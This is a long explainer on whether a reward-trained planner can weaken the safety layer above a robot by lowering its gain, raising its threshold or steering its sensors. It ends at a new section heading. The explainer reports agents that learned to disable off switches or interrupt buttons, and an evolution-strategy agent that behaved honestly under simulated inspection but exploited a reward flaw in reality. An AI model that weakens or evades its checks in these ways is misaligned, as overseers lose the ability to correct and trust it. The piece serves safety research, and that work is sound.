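# Can a learned planner weaken its own safety reflexes by changing their gain, threshold or context?

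## The planner, the safety layer and the three indirect routes

A safety layer is a lower-level mechanism in a robot or other AI agent that blocks, replaces or corrects dangerous actions. The planner above it chooses actions to earn reward or reach a goal, and in many recent designs it is learned. Engineers separate the two because their jobs have different requirements. A planner has to handle tasks nobody foresaw, and it can often take a second to compute an answer. A safety layer has to be quick enough to stop an arm before it hits someone, and it helps a great deal if the layer is simple enough for somebody to prove things about it. A fast, automatic safety layer is called a reflex, a term borrowed from physiology.

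Designers often also let the planner adjust how strongly the layer reacts, at what level of danger it starts to react, or what information it works from, and they have good reasons for this. But a planner trained on reward might use these same adjustments to get around the layer while the layer keeps running normally. We call this an indirect bypass.

### Learning from reward

Many planners acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard account, in which an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot arm, say, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects) and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a number, the reward. The rule that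 maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ of all rewards $r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return reflects safety only if the designer builds safety into the reward. Even then, a penalty for dangerous actions only makes them less attractive, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to take a dangerous action to discover the penalty.

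The reward is also only a stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as optimisation that raises the measured reward while degrading the true objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. The concern here is the reverse, a robot that learns to keep a danger sensor from triggering without becoming any safer.

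### A reflex in the spine and a shield in software

The withdrawal reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. *Modulation of the nociceptive withdrawal reflex in walking* (Reeves, Thacker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a damaging stimulus activates thin sensory fibres called A-delta fibres, the signal crosses several synapses in the spinal cord, and a coordinated set of muscles moves the limb away. To find the reflex, the researchers looked for muscle activity between 60 and 200 milliseconds after the stimulus. The basic circuit is in the spinal cord, but the brain can turn its response up or down, as it does when it suppresses pain.

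The standard software counterpart is the shield, a safety layer that checks actions against a formal model of the environment and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden state. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to one litre a second flows out, and between one and two litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learner tries to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

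The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when it holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at two litres a second adds six litres and could fill the tank if nobody draws water. The shield therefore acts before anything has gone wrong. The algorithm that computes it treats the environment as an opponent in a game and permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

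Engineers can put a shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to pick from. A shield placed after the learner lets it pick any action, then replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both versions come from the same strategy, the most permissive one that still wins the safety game. The first version needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, while the second works with any algorithm. However, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that overriding the learner's choices can slow exploration and blur the link between an action and its reward.

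Because of that blurring, the designer must decide what reward the learner records for an unsafe action it proposed when the shield executed a safe one instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The designer can assign a punishment, which discourages the unsafe action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy excludes it. Or the designer can give the unsafe proposal the reward that the safe substitute earned, in which case unsafe proposals may well be part of the optimal policy, since the shield always replaces them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. A policy trained this way may be safe only with the shield, and anything that later weakens the shield exposes unsafe choices that it had been correcting.

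### Guarantees below, learning above

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a group of neuroscientists and engineers proposed this two-level arrangement as a general plan for robots (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025 with about seventy participants. The group argues that current AI lacks a hierarchy separating fast, safe responses from slow, flexible ones, and they want control theory with formal safety guarantees at the lower levels and learned policies above. Their model is the body, where spinal reflexes handle withdrawal from pain and correction of posture, so the cortex can plan without attending to balance at every moment. The roadmap's timeline is within five years for robots with force, pressure and temperature sensors that trigger withdrawal reflexes, and five to ten years for the full hybrid of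 guaranteed lower levels and learned upper ones.

A proof about the lower level holds for the settings it assumes. When the upper level can change those settings, the proof applies to the running robot only if it covers the whole range of changes.

Robot builders already use versions of the split. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys defences for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. In the architecture it describes, a slow loop running about once a second uses language models to translate instructions into formal limits, and a fast loop running about a hundred times a second enforces those limits on every movement. The fast loop has no grasp of what the instructions mean. Whatever the slow loop defines as safe is what the fast loop protects. (The models that write the limits are separate from the one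 that proposes the movements, which is some comfort, though they are learned systems too.)

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, instead trained the reflex itself. Their lower layer, modelled loosely on the brainstem, receives the planned trajectory, the robot's posture and the positions of nearby obstacles, and outputs the movement the robot makes. Across six simulated settings with obstacles, it completed 52.8% of tasks without a collision, against 23.7% for the strongest competing safety method. This large gain reflects more finished tasks as much as greater safety. When the robot had to pick up a cube among moving obstacles, the new layer collided in 31% of trials and the best of the older filters in 28%. This is consistent with the training, which rewarded the layer for completing the task and following the plan as well as for avoiding collisions. Training the layer this way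 also leaves it without the formal guarantee that Zador and colleagues want in the lowest layer. The planner stayed frozen while the layer trained, so the planner could not learn to circumvent it.

### Why anyone would make the layer adjustable

A fixed setting is too cautious in some places and too lax in others. Könighofer and colleagues show how too much caution can hurt performance, using a simulated delivery drone that flies among buildings in a wind with a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. Their shield blocks an action if the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps would exceed a threshold even if the drone flew as safely as possible afterwards. With the threshold at zero, the drone learned to take the longest route, around all the buildings, and ended with a lower reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between them, only slightly further from the walls than an unshielded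 drone. It also learned faster and got more reward than with the strict shield or no shield, though it crashed more often during training than with the strict one.

Someone chooses the number. In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the user enters it, and in a test world with slippery floors it determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. Safety filters correct continuous movements, such as steering or joint speed, as little as possible. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a single parameter that adjusts such a filter from permissive to intervening early.

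A safety layer learned from data can have the opposite problem, a setting that is too lax. Learned estimates of safety tend to be worse in situations that were rare in training, so a threshold that works in familiar situations lets dangerous actions through in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) addresses this with a filter that checks each prediction against what happens next. If the filter overestimates safety too often, it requires a wider margin before letting the task policy act. After a run of accurate predictions, it narrows the margin. In a simulated car and a standard navigation benchmark, this produced fewer violations than a fixed threshold.

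Some designs let the risk threshold move in only one direction. In the driving system of *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit on acceptable risk is $\tau_0 - \lambda \max(0, \rho - 1)$, where $\tau_0$ is the normal limit, $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $\rho$ measures how much faster the world is changing than the agent can adapt. The subtracted term is never negative, so the formula can make the shield stricter than normal but never looser. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a two-way version, in which the shield relaxes as the agent becomes more proficient. Elsewhere in the article, they note that the usual assurance that learning converges under a shield depends on the shield's corrections staying fixed over time.

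In all of these examples a person or a fixed formula turns the dial. The trouble starts when a policy trained on reward does.

### Three ways to silence a detector

Suppose a detector fires when gain times signal exceeds a threshold. The signal is the sensor's reading of danger, and the gain is how strongly the detector responds to it. With a signal of 0.8, a gain of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the product is 0.8, so the detector fires. There are three ways to stop it from firing without switching it off.

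| What changed | Actual danger | Sensor reading | Gain | Threshold | Gain × reading | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Gain lowered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | No |
| Threshold raised | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| Context: the sensor misses half the danger | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Context: the danger is really lower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |

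Lowering the gain and raising the threshold have the same effect on whether the detector fires. It fires when the signal exceeds the threshold divided by the gain, so cutting the gain from 1 to 0.6 is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.83. The two changes differ when responses vary in strength, because a lower gain weakens every response that still occurs, while a higher threshold can delay strong responses without weakening them.

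Context works differently because the planner needs no access to the layer's settings. It only has to choose where to go, what to point the sensor at or, if the layer learns, what data the layer learns from. Ordinary planning does this all the time, so the route is hard to close. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind. Its filter relies on a learned model of the robot's motion, with a safety margin to absorb the model's errors. At one fixed margin, the share of errors that the margin covered ranged from 0.003 to 0.95 depending on which trained policy the filter was supervising, because the policies took the robot to different places. The result shows that ordinary training can lead a robot into the filter's weak spots, but not that a policy sought them out. The self-adjusting filter of Huriot and colleagues has a related exposure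 in principle, since the task policy helps determine which predictions enter the record that sets the margin.

### Telling tuning from bypass

The last two rows of the table are identical from the sensor reading onwards. In one, the robot has moved somewhere safer, which is what a designer hopes a planner will do. In the other, it has found an angle from which the sensor detects only half of what is there. Inspecting the detector cannot tell these cases apart. They differ in whether the real danger fell along with the response, and checking that requires measuring danger independently of the detector.

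Lowering a gain can also be harmless. The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps the gaze steady by turning the eyes against each movement of the head, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. New glasses change the gain it needs. Zador and colleagues describe how the cerebellum detects the resulting slip of the image across the retina and recalibrates the reflex over hours or days. This error drives the adjustment, so the gain settles where the error is small. If a planner lowered a gain because doing so brought in more reward, nothing comparable would keep the gain near the right value.

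Walking makes the test a little harder to apply. Reeves and colleagues gave sixteen people on a treadmill small electric shocks to the arch of the foot at different points in the stride, and the size of the reflex varied with the phase of the stride in all but one of the muscles they recorded. Bending the knee sharply does little harm while the leg is swinging, but can make the person fall when that leg is bearing weight. *Identification of a novel spinal nociceptive-motor gate control for Aδ pain stimuli* reports that spinal circuits in rats briefly delay the withdrawal of a paw until the animal has a stable stance. Holding back the response at these moments lowers the risk to the whole animal, even though the threat to the foot is no smaller, because the response itself has become more dangerous. So "real danger" has to include the harm that the safety response would cause, and a planner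 that cuts the gain of a robot's emergency stop on a staircase may be doing the right thing.

### Ability, incentive and observed behaviour

Three questions about indirect bypass are easy to confuse. The first is whether the planner can weaken the safety layer, which depends on which settings it can write to and how much its choices affect what the layer senses. The second is whether training gives it an incentive to do so, which depends on which behavior is rewarded and whether the layer's interventions reduce the planner's reward. The third is whether anyone has seen it happen, which only experiments and incident records can answer.

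Whether a planner can weaken its reflexes, whether it has an incentive to, and whether it does are separate questions. A planner may have full control of a gain but no reason to lower it, because the reward already penalizes collisions heavily, or it may have a strong incentive but no access. A planner with both may still behave well in every test so far, because it never discovered the exploit during training or because something else prevents it from using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of language models on coding tasks, measured separately whether a model could work out how to exploit the tests that graded it and whether it did so. Open exploitation appeared only in models that also showed this understanding, but training in safe behaviour could partly suppress the exploitation while the understanding remained. For models like those, the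 absence of exploitation is only weak evidence that they don't know how to do it.

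## Theory: when training gives the planner a reason to weaken the layer

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes, and its planner sets the gain of its safety layer. The long route earns the planner a reward of 6. The shortcut earns 10 but runs close to people. The safety layer blocks the shortcut when the gain is high and allows it when the gain is low. If the robot takes the shortcut, it hits someone with probability $p$, and the planner then receives a penalty of 100.

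The planner can get a reward of 6 with the gain high, or an average of $10 - 100p$ from the shortcut with the gain low, where $p$ is the probability of a collision. Lowering the gain therefore increases its expected reward whenever $10 - 100p > 6$, or $p < 0.04$. At $p = 0.01$ the shortcut yields 9 on average, so a planner that leaves the gain high gives up an average of 3 per trip. At $p = 0.1$ the shortcut yields 0 on average, so the planner has no reason to lower the gain. If the designer left the harm out of the reward, the shortcut yields 10 whatever $p$ is, and lowering the gain always increases the reward.

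So a collision penalty helps, but only if it is about the right size. If a collision does 1,000 units of harm and the reward subtracts only 100, the shortcut is worth taking only when $p$ is below 0.004, but it gives the planner more reward than the long way whenever $p$ is below 0.04. Between those values, the planner gains by taking a risk its designer would refuse. The planner also has to learn $p$ from experience, which is hard when collisions are rare. At $p = 0.05$ the shortcut has an expected reward of 5, which is worse than the long way. But a planner that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no collision, in which case every trip has brought a reward of 10.

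This argument assumes that the planner compares the two returns and chooses the option with the larger one. Not all reinforcement-learning algorithms do this when something overrides their actions, and whether one does depends on seemingly minor bookkeeping details.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

The loop of states, actions and rewards from the previous section is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the agent executes whatever action its policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. They pair an ordinary decision process $\mathcal{M}$ with a rule $\mathcal{P}_A$ for which action gets executed, and call the pair a modified-action decision process. $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. It equals $\pi(a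 \mid s)$ when nobody overrides the agent, and a shield makes it zero for every forbidden action. Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ depends on the whole policy and not just on the current proposal, the model also covers a supervisor who simulates the policy before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt do not discuss adjustable gains, but their definition covers them if the state includes the current gain. An action that writes a new gain then moves the system to a different state, where $\mathcal{P}_A$ treats the same proposal differently.

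They distinguish two ways in which a learner might adapt to overrides that reduce its reward. The first, which they call an adversarial state incentive, is to steer towards states where the overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch beforehand. Lowering a gain, raising a threshold or driving to where the sensors work badly would all be examples. The second, an adversarial policy incentive, is to shape the policy itself so that the override does not trigger at the current step. The learner can do this by fooling a learned filter, as an agent playing the video game *Road Runner* did, but also by proposing safe actions, so "adversarial" is sometimes too strong a word.

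Their test for either incentive starts from the final trained policy. If that policy would be the same for every possible $\mathcal{P}_A$, the learner cannot be avoiding overrides, because it does not respond to them.

### What the algorithm is solving for

Textbooks describe the goal of reinforcement learning in several ways that are equivalent as long as the policy's choices are executed, but that differ when the safety layer overrides those choices.

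The most direct approach is reward maximisation, which looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and keeping what scores well, regardless of why. Since the score includes the effect of every override, the best-scoring policy is the best one for the world with overrides in it. Both incentives are present, and the arithmetic of the shortcut applies unchanged.

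Q-learning, one of the oldest and best-known algorithms, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Under this equation, an action is worth its immediate reward $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ plus the value of the best action available next, discounted by $\gamma$. $\mathcal{P}_A$ does not appear in it, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, and neither incentive is present. In the shortcut example, such a learner values the junction as though the shortcut were open, whether the gain is high or low, so lowering the gain does not raise that value.

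A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces "the best action next" with "the action taken next", and here the overrides create an ambiguity. It could mean the action the policy would have chosen, in which case the solution is the same as for Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt call this version Virtual Sarsa. Or it could mean the action that was executed:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

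This is the empirical policy value objective, and Empirical Sarsa pursues it. It takes account of overrides at later steps but ignores the one that may happen now, so it has the state incentive and lacks the policy incentive. The result is odd. At high gain, the learner proposes the shortcut and is overridden every time. One step earlier, however, it values the high-gain junction at 6 and the low-gain junction at $10 - 100p$, so it lowers the gain before it gets there. (The objective can also fail to have a solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a small world in which every candidate policy makes some other policy look better.)

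The proof that Q-learning reaches the override-free solution requires training to execute every action in every state over and over. According to the paper, ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this when actions are being overridden. A more reliable veto makes the requirement harder to meet, and a layer that always vetoes the shortcut at high gain violates it. Because the shortcut is never executed there, Q-learning's estimate of its value never changes. If that estimate started at zero, the learner rates the high-gain junction at 6 and the low-gain one at $10 - 100p$, and it lowers the gain after all.

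### What the algorithms did

To test the analysis, Langlois and Everitt built a small task with a supervisor who relies on simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either place, it can do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent gets a reward of −3.

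Each algorithm trained in 100 independent runs of 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task. The last two columns give results from two further tasks.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
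| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest policy, which chooses reality and completes the job everywhere, would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began training close to that policy because of the order in which the code broke ties, then learned policies that earned less reward. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The supervisor ran throughout and correctly judged what it was shown, so this is an indirect bypass through context. In this three-state world, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms to learn this behavior.

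Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents are preferable here despite scoring the worst, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns that the reward is flawed.

The two further tasks come from an earlier set of safety tests. In one, an agent crossing a grid may be stopped for good at a certain square unless it first makes a detour to press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace the agent's own 90% of the time. A sensible agent would leave both the off switch and the whisky alone, but none of the four algorithms did both. Those that take account of overrides avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, while those that ignore overrides left the switch alone but drank the whisky. (Virtual Sarsa was less settled than the table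 suggests, since individual runs wavered on the off switch.) The mathematics cannot distinguish a supervisor's intervention from damage the agent has done to itself, because both come between the policy's choice and the executed action.

These tasks are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state and action. The proofs leave out policy gradient methods, which many robots use and which adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems to raise the return. In an extra experiment, Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, on a three-way choice where the less a policy favoured an action, the more likely that action was to be executed. The evolution strategy learned to exploit the inversion and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both Sarsas averaged −0.46. REINFORCE ended at −0.54 with a policy unlike any of the others,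 and Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for future work.

### Blindness as a goal

Five years earlier, Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had set out to make agents ignore overrides. They worried that if an operator's red button costs a learning agent reward when pressed, the agent may in time learn to disable the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) paraphrases their definition of a safely interruptible agent as one whose eventual policy has the same expected value whether or not interruptions happen during training. The agent should learn how the world works without learning when it gets interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. They also extended the result to idealised agents too powerful to run on any computer,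 provided the environment is deterministic. A note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents this as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction without resisting or manipulating the people who correct them.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes what goes wrong without such a property. An agent in a grid world earns reward by staying on a blue square, and an operator can press a button to move it away. If the operator uses the button during training, the agent learns by trial and error to walk to the button, disable it and return to the blue square. This policy earns 9,945, only slightly less than the theoretical maximum, because the detour loses very little reward compared with the interruptions it prevents. The paper proposes giving the agent a simulated version of events while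 the button is down, so that its own records contain no interruption.

This agent also learned a table of Q-values, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof. The two results are compatible if the interruptions reached the agent as movements of its body rather than as actions somebody else had chosen. The interruptions would then have been part of the world it was learning about.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) places the requirement on the goal rather than the algorithm, defining a goal as interruptible only if the possibility of an interruption never changes which actions are optimal. The robot's reward fails this test because the planner has no use for the gain control without a veto, but once the layer can veto the shortcut, lowering the gain becomes the best first move for any $p$ below 0.04. A planner that pursues this reward competently has an incentive to lower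 the gain, and only a learner that is in some way mistaken about its world lacks it.

Mistakes of that sort can cause accidents. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action model to agents that see only part of their surroundings and have to rely on memory. In its simulations, a pilot or a collision-avoidance system sometimes took over a drone's steering for a while. During the takeover, the drone's network kept updating its memory with the results of manoeuvres it had not chosen, and the drone was more likely to collide after the network regained control. The best of the networks that received information about the interruption had 74% fewer collisions after handback than the standard network. This is a good safety reason to tell the planner about overrides, but a planner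 would need the same information to avoid them.

### Which action goes into the record

A designer has some choice in whether the learner is blind. Learning algorithms improve a policy from a record of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. When the planner proposes the shortcut and the layer makes the robot take the long way, the designer has to decide which of the two to record as the action.

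With the same algorithm, reward and layer, the planner's Q-learning update at the high-gain junction depends on which action is recorded. If the record is "long way, reward 6", the planner learns the value of the long way and nothing about the shortcut. If it is "shortcut, reward 6", the planner learns that proposing the shortcut at high gain earns 6. At low gain, the same proposal earns $10 - 100p$. The planner can then learn that the gain affects its reward, and for small $p$ it will lower the gain.

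In the second case, the learner treats the layer as part of its environment, and in some states its proposals lead to poor results. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the standard objectives all amount to maximising reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest using this approach to solve the whisky problem. If the designer records the proposed action after the whisky and the executed action around the off switch, Q-learning can handle both correctly. This works only if the override depends solely on what the policy does in the current state, and if the designer knows in advance which interventions the planner should notice. A gain that the planner should tune for good reasons but not for bad ones is hard to classify this way, because the planner should notice the layer's interventions in the first case and not in the second.

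Many algorithms also leave little choice about whether to record the proposed or the executed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own behaviour, work best with the proposed action, because the executed one did not come from that policy. Off-policy methods, which can learn from other policies' behaviour, may do better with the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) is stricter and says on-policy methods must store the proposed action. Its experiments used an on-policy method, proximal policy optimisation, because it is popular in robotics. Krasowski and colleagues list seventeen general-purpose methods that replace or correct actions after the learner has proposed them. By a count of their table, eleven record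 the proposed action and two the executed one. So the common practice makes the planner sensitive to the layer. This is mostly an advantage when the layer is fixed, but it becomes a concern once the planner can also set the gain.

Performance pushes in the same direction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that a Q-learner which ignores its safety filter can end up with a poor policy, because the safe action closest to the one it ranks highest need not be the best safe action. For example, if a robot would do best to jump a puddle at full speed but is only allowed to go at half speed, it should walk around the puddle rather than jump at half speed. To fix this, the paper has the learner choose the best action within the safe set and apply the same restriction when it estimates future values. The learned values then depend on the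 filter, including any of its settings that can be adjusted.

### How much a layer costs its planner

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also in effect measured the incentive, although that was not their aim. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that was slightly too large for the space it was allowed to use, so following the path perfectly meant leaving that space. The return they report depends only on how closely the drone followed the path, and its maximum is 250. They measured it with the safety filter on and off.

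A drone trained without the filter scored 200 with it and 222 without it, so its planner would gain 22 if it could switch the filter off. A drone trained with the filter and a moderate penalty for being corrected scored 214 with it and 31 without it. This planner had come to depend on the filter, and removing it would lower its score by 183. With a penalty ten times as large, the drone scored 211 with or without the filter.

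The incentive to weaken a layer can therefore be negative, for example when the planner was trained with the layer in place. *CBF-RL* (2025) found a similar dependence with a filter that limits how fast a robot may approach danger. A policy trained only on filtered actions worked well with the filter and much worse without it. It is unclear how much protection this dependence gives, because these tests removed the filter abruptly and the policies had no chance to learn to work without it. A planner that can lower a gain a little at a time, and keeps learning as it does so, might get past the initial drop in performance and reach the improvement that the 222 shows was possible.

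### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Many filters correct an unsafe action by projection, which replaces it with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the planner can propose any action and learns from experience what results. The second makes the filter the last step of the policy and trains through it, using the derivative of the projection to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

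The two arrangements provably have the same optimal value. For algorithms that choose actions with some randomness and estimate the value of states rather than individual actions, the updates are also identical at every step. For algorithms that choose actions deterministically, the two arrangements can lead to different results because of an effect called action aliasing.

Action aliasing occurs when a filter maps several unsafe proposals to the same safe action. If a filter caps a robot's speed at 1, proposals of 1.2, 3 and 10 all result in a speed of 1. They earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so the planner cannot learn from experience that 10 was further above the cap than 1.2. If the filter is part of the environment, the learned value is flat above the cap. If it is part of the policy, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is zero in that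 direction. Either way, the planner gets no signal to lower its proposals.

In experiments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, the loss of signal did more damage when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With a deterministic algorithm, the policy version did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. The environment version was less affected, apparently because an imperfect estimate of value isn't perfectly flat. Adding terms to the training objective that discourage large corrections made the policy version perform as well as the environment version or better, but took 3 to 12 times the computing time.

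Now let the planner choose the gain as well. Say it proposes a speed $u$ and a gain $g$, and the layer caps the speed at $L(g)$, with a higher gain meaning a lower cap. If the reward $r$ rises with the executed speed and the proposal is over the cap, then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial g} = r'(L(g))\,L'(g) < 0.$$

Once the cap limits a planner's speed, changing the proposed speed has no effect on the reward, because different proposals lead to the same executed speed (aliasing). Lowering the gain still raises the reward, so training has a learning signal only for the gain.

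The usual remedy for aliasing somewhat increases the pressure to weaken the layer. It subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction, typically $w(u - L(g))^2$, where $w$ sets its weight. This restores a reason to propose lower speeds, but the penalty also shrinks when the cap goes up, which adds another negative term, $2w(u - L(g))\,L'(g)$, to the slope with respect to the gain. Because the penalty depends only on the gap between the proposed speed and the cap, the planner can reduce it by proposing a lower speed or by weakening the layer. The extra pressure fades as the proposals come down to the cap, but the original pressure from $r$ remains.

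### The case of the perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training under the right kind of filter loses no performance in the long run compared with the best policy that is always safe. This seems to remove most of the worry that training will weaken the safety layer, because training has no obvious reason to push against a layer that doesn't reduce the planner's performance.

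The right kind of filter is one they call perfect, or least restrictive. Start with the set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Around these are states from which failure may already be unavoidable, such as a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall. The rest form the largest safe region, from anywhere in which the agent can stay safe for ever. In a given state, an action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside this region. A perfect filter $\phi(s,a)$ has two properties everywhere in the region:

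1. whatever action the planner proposes, the filter's output is safe;
2. if the proposed action was already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

Everything a planner does through the filter is safe, by the first property, and every safe policy passes through unchanged, by the second. The behaviours available through the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the best of them is the best safe policy. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, because the algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered world, then the policy executed through the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return in the real one.

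Oh and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated wheeled robot, using five random seeds. One filter simulated the consequences of each proposal, including whether the robot could still stop. With this filter, there were no safety violations during training, and the final return was at least as high as that of two methods without a filter. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

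The theorem answers the complaint that safety filters hold learning back, but the planner could still gain from a weaker filter. The theorem's comparison is with the best *safe* policy, and an unsafe one may earn more. In the delivery example, a perfect filter vetoes the shortcut for any $p$ above zero, and the best safe return is 6, but at $p = 0.01$ the shortcut is still worth 9. The theorem also depends on the planner being unable to change the filter, and an adjustable gain removes that condition.

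The convergence result assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe region, that the world and the reward rule do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change either. A planner that moves the gain changes the filter from one moment to the next. Counting the gain as part of the state fixes this, because a single fixed rule then covers all settings. But the filter is still imperfect at any setting low enough to let the shortcut through or high enough to block harmless actions. If a separate learning process adjusts the gain while the planner trains, the planner's world also keeps changing, and the convergence result no longer applies.

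A planner that can change the gain can also break the assumption that the robot starts in the safe region. With a fixed perfect filter, a robot that starts there never leaves. But if the planner lowers the gain for one second and the robot leaves the region, raising the gain again does not restore the filter's guarantee, which covers only states from which a safe action still exists.

An adjustable gain keeps the safety half of the theorem if every setting the planner can reach has the first property. The robot then stays safe even at the lowest of those settings. If that setting also has the second property, and changing the gain carries no penalty, the planner can still reach the best safe return. It would then have every reason to lower the gain, but doing so would be harmless. The engineering problem is to prove the first property for the whole range of settings and to ensure that the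 planner cannot set the gain outside it.

Limiting the gain does not stop the planner from changing the context. The filter in the theorem reads the true state $s$, but a real filter reads sensors or a learned estimate, which the planner can influence at any gain.

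## How the brain turns nociception down under stress and hunger

In animals, the brain can change both how much it takes to trigger the withdrawal reflex and how strong the movement is. Physiologists call this descending modulation, because the signals travel down from the brain to the spinal cord. It adjusts nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of actual or possible tissue damage. Pain is the felt experience, and one can occur without the other. *Shifting the Balance* (Chen and Heinricher, 2022) gives the example of an animal that escapes a predator despite injuries that would normally be very painful. If the animal stopped to tend a wounded leg, the predator would probably catch it.

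Most of the evidence comes from mice and rats. Nobody can directly measure what the animals feel, so experimenters time and count their movements. Researchers call a drop in responses to harmful stimuli analgesia, and they call a rise hyperalgesia.

### From the forebrain to the spinal cord

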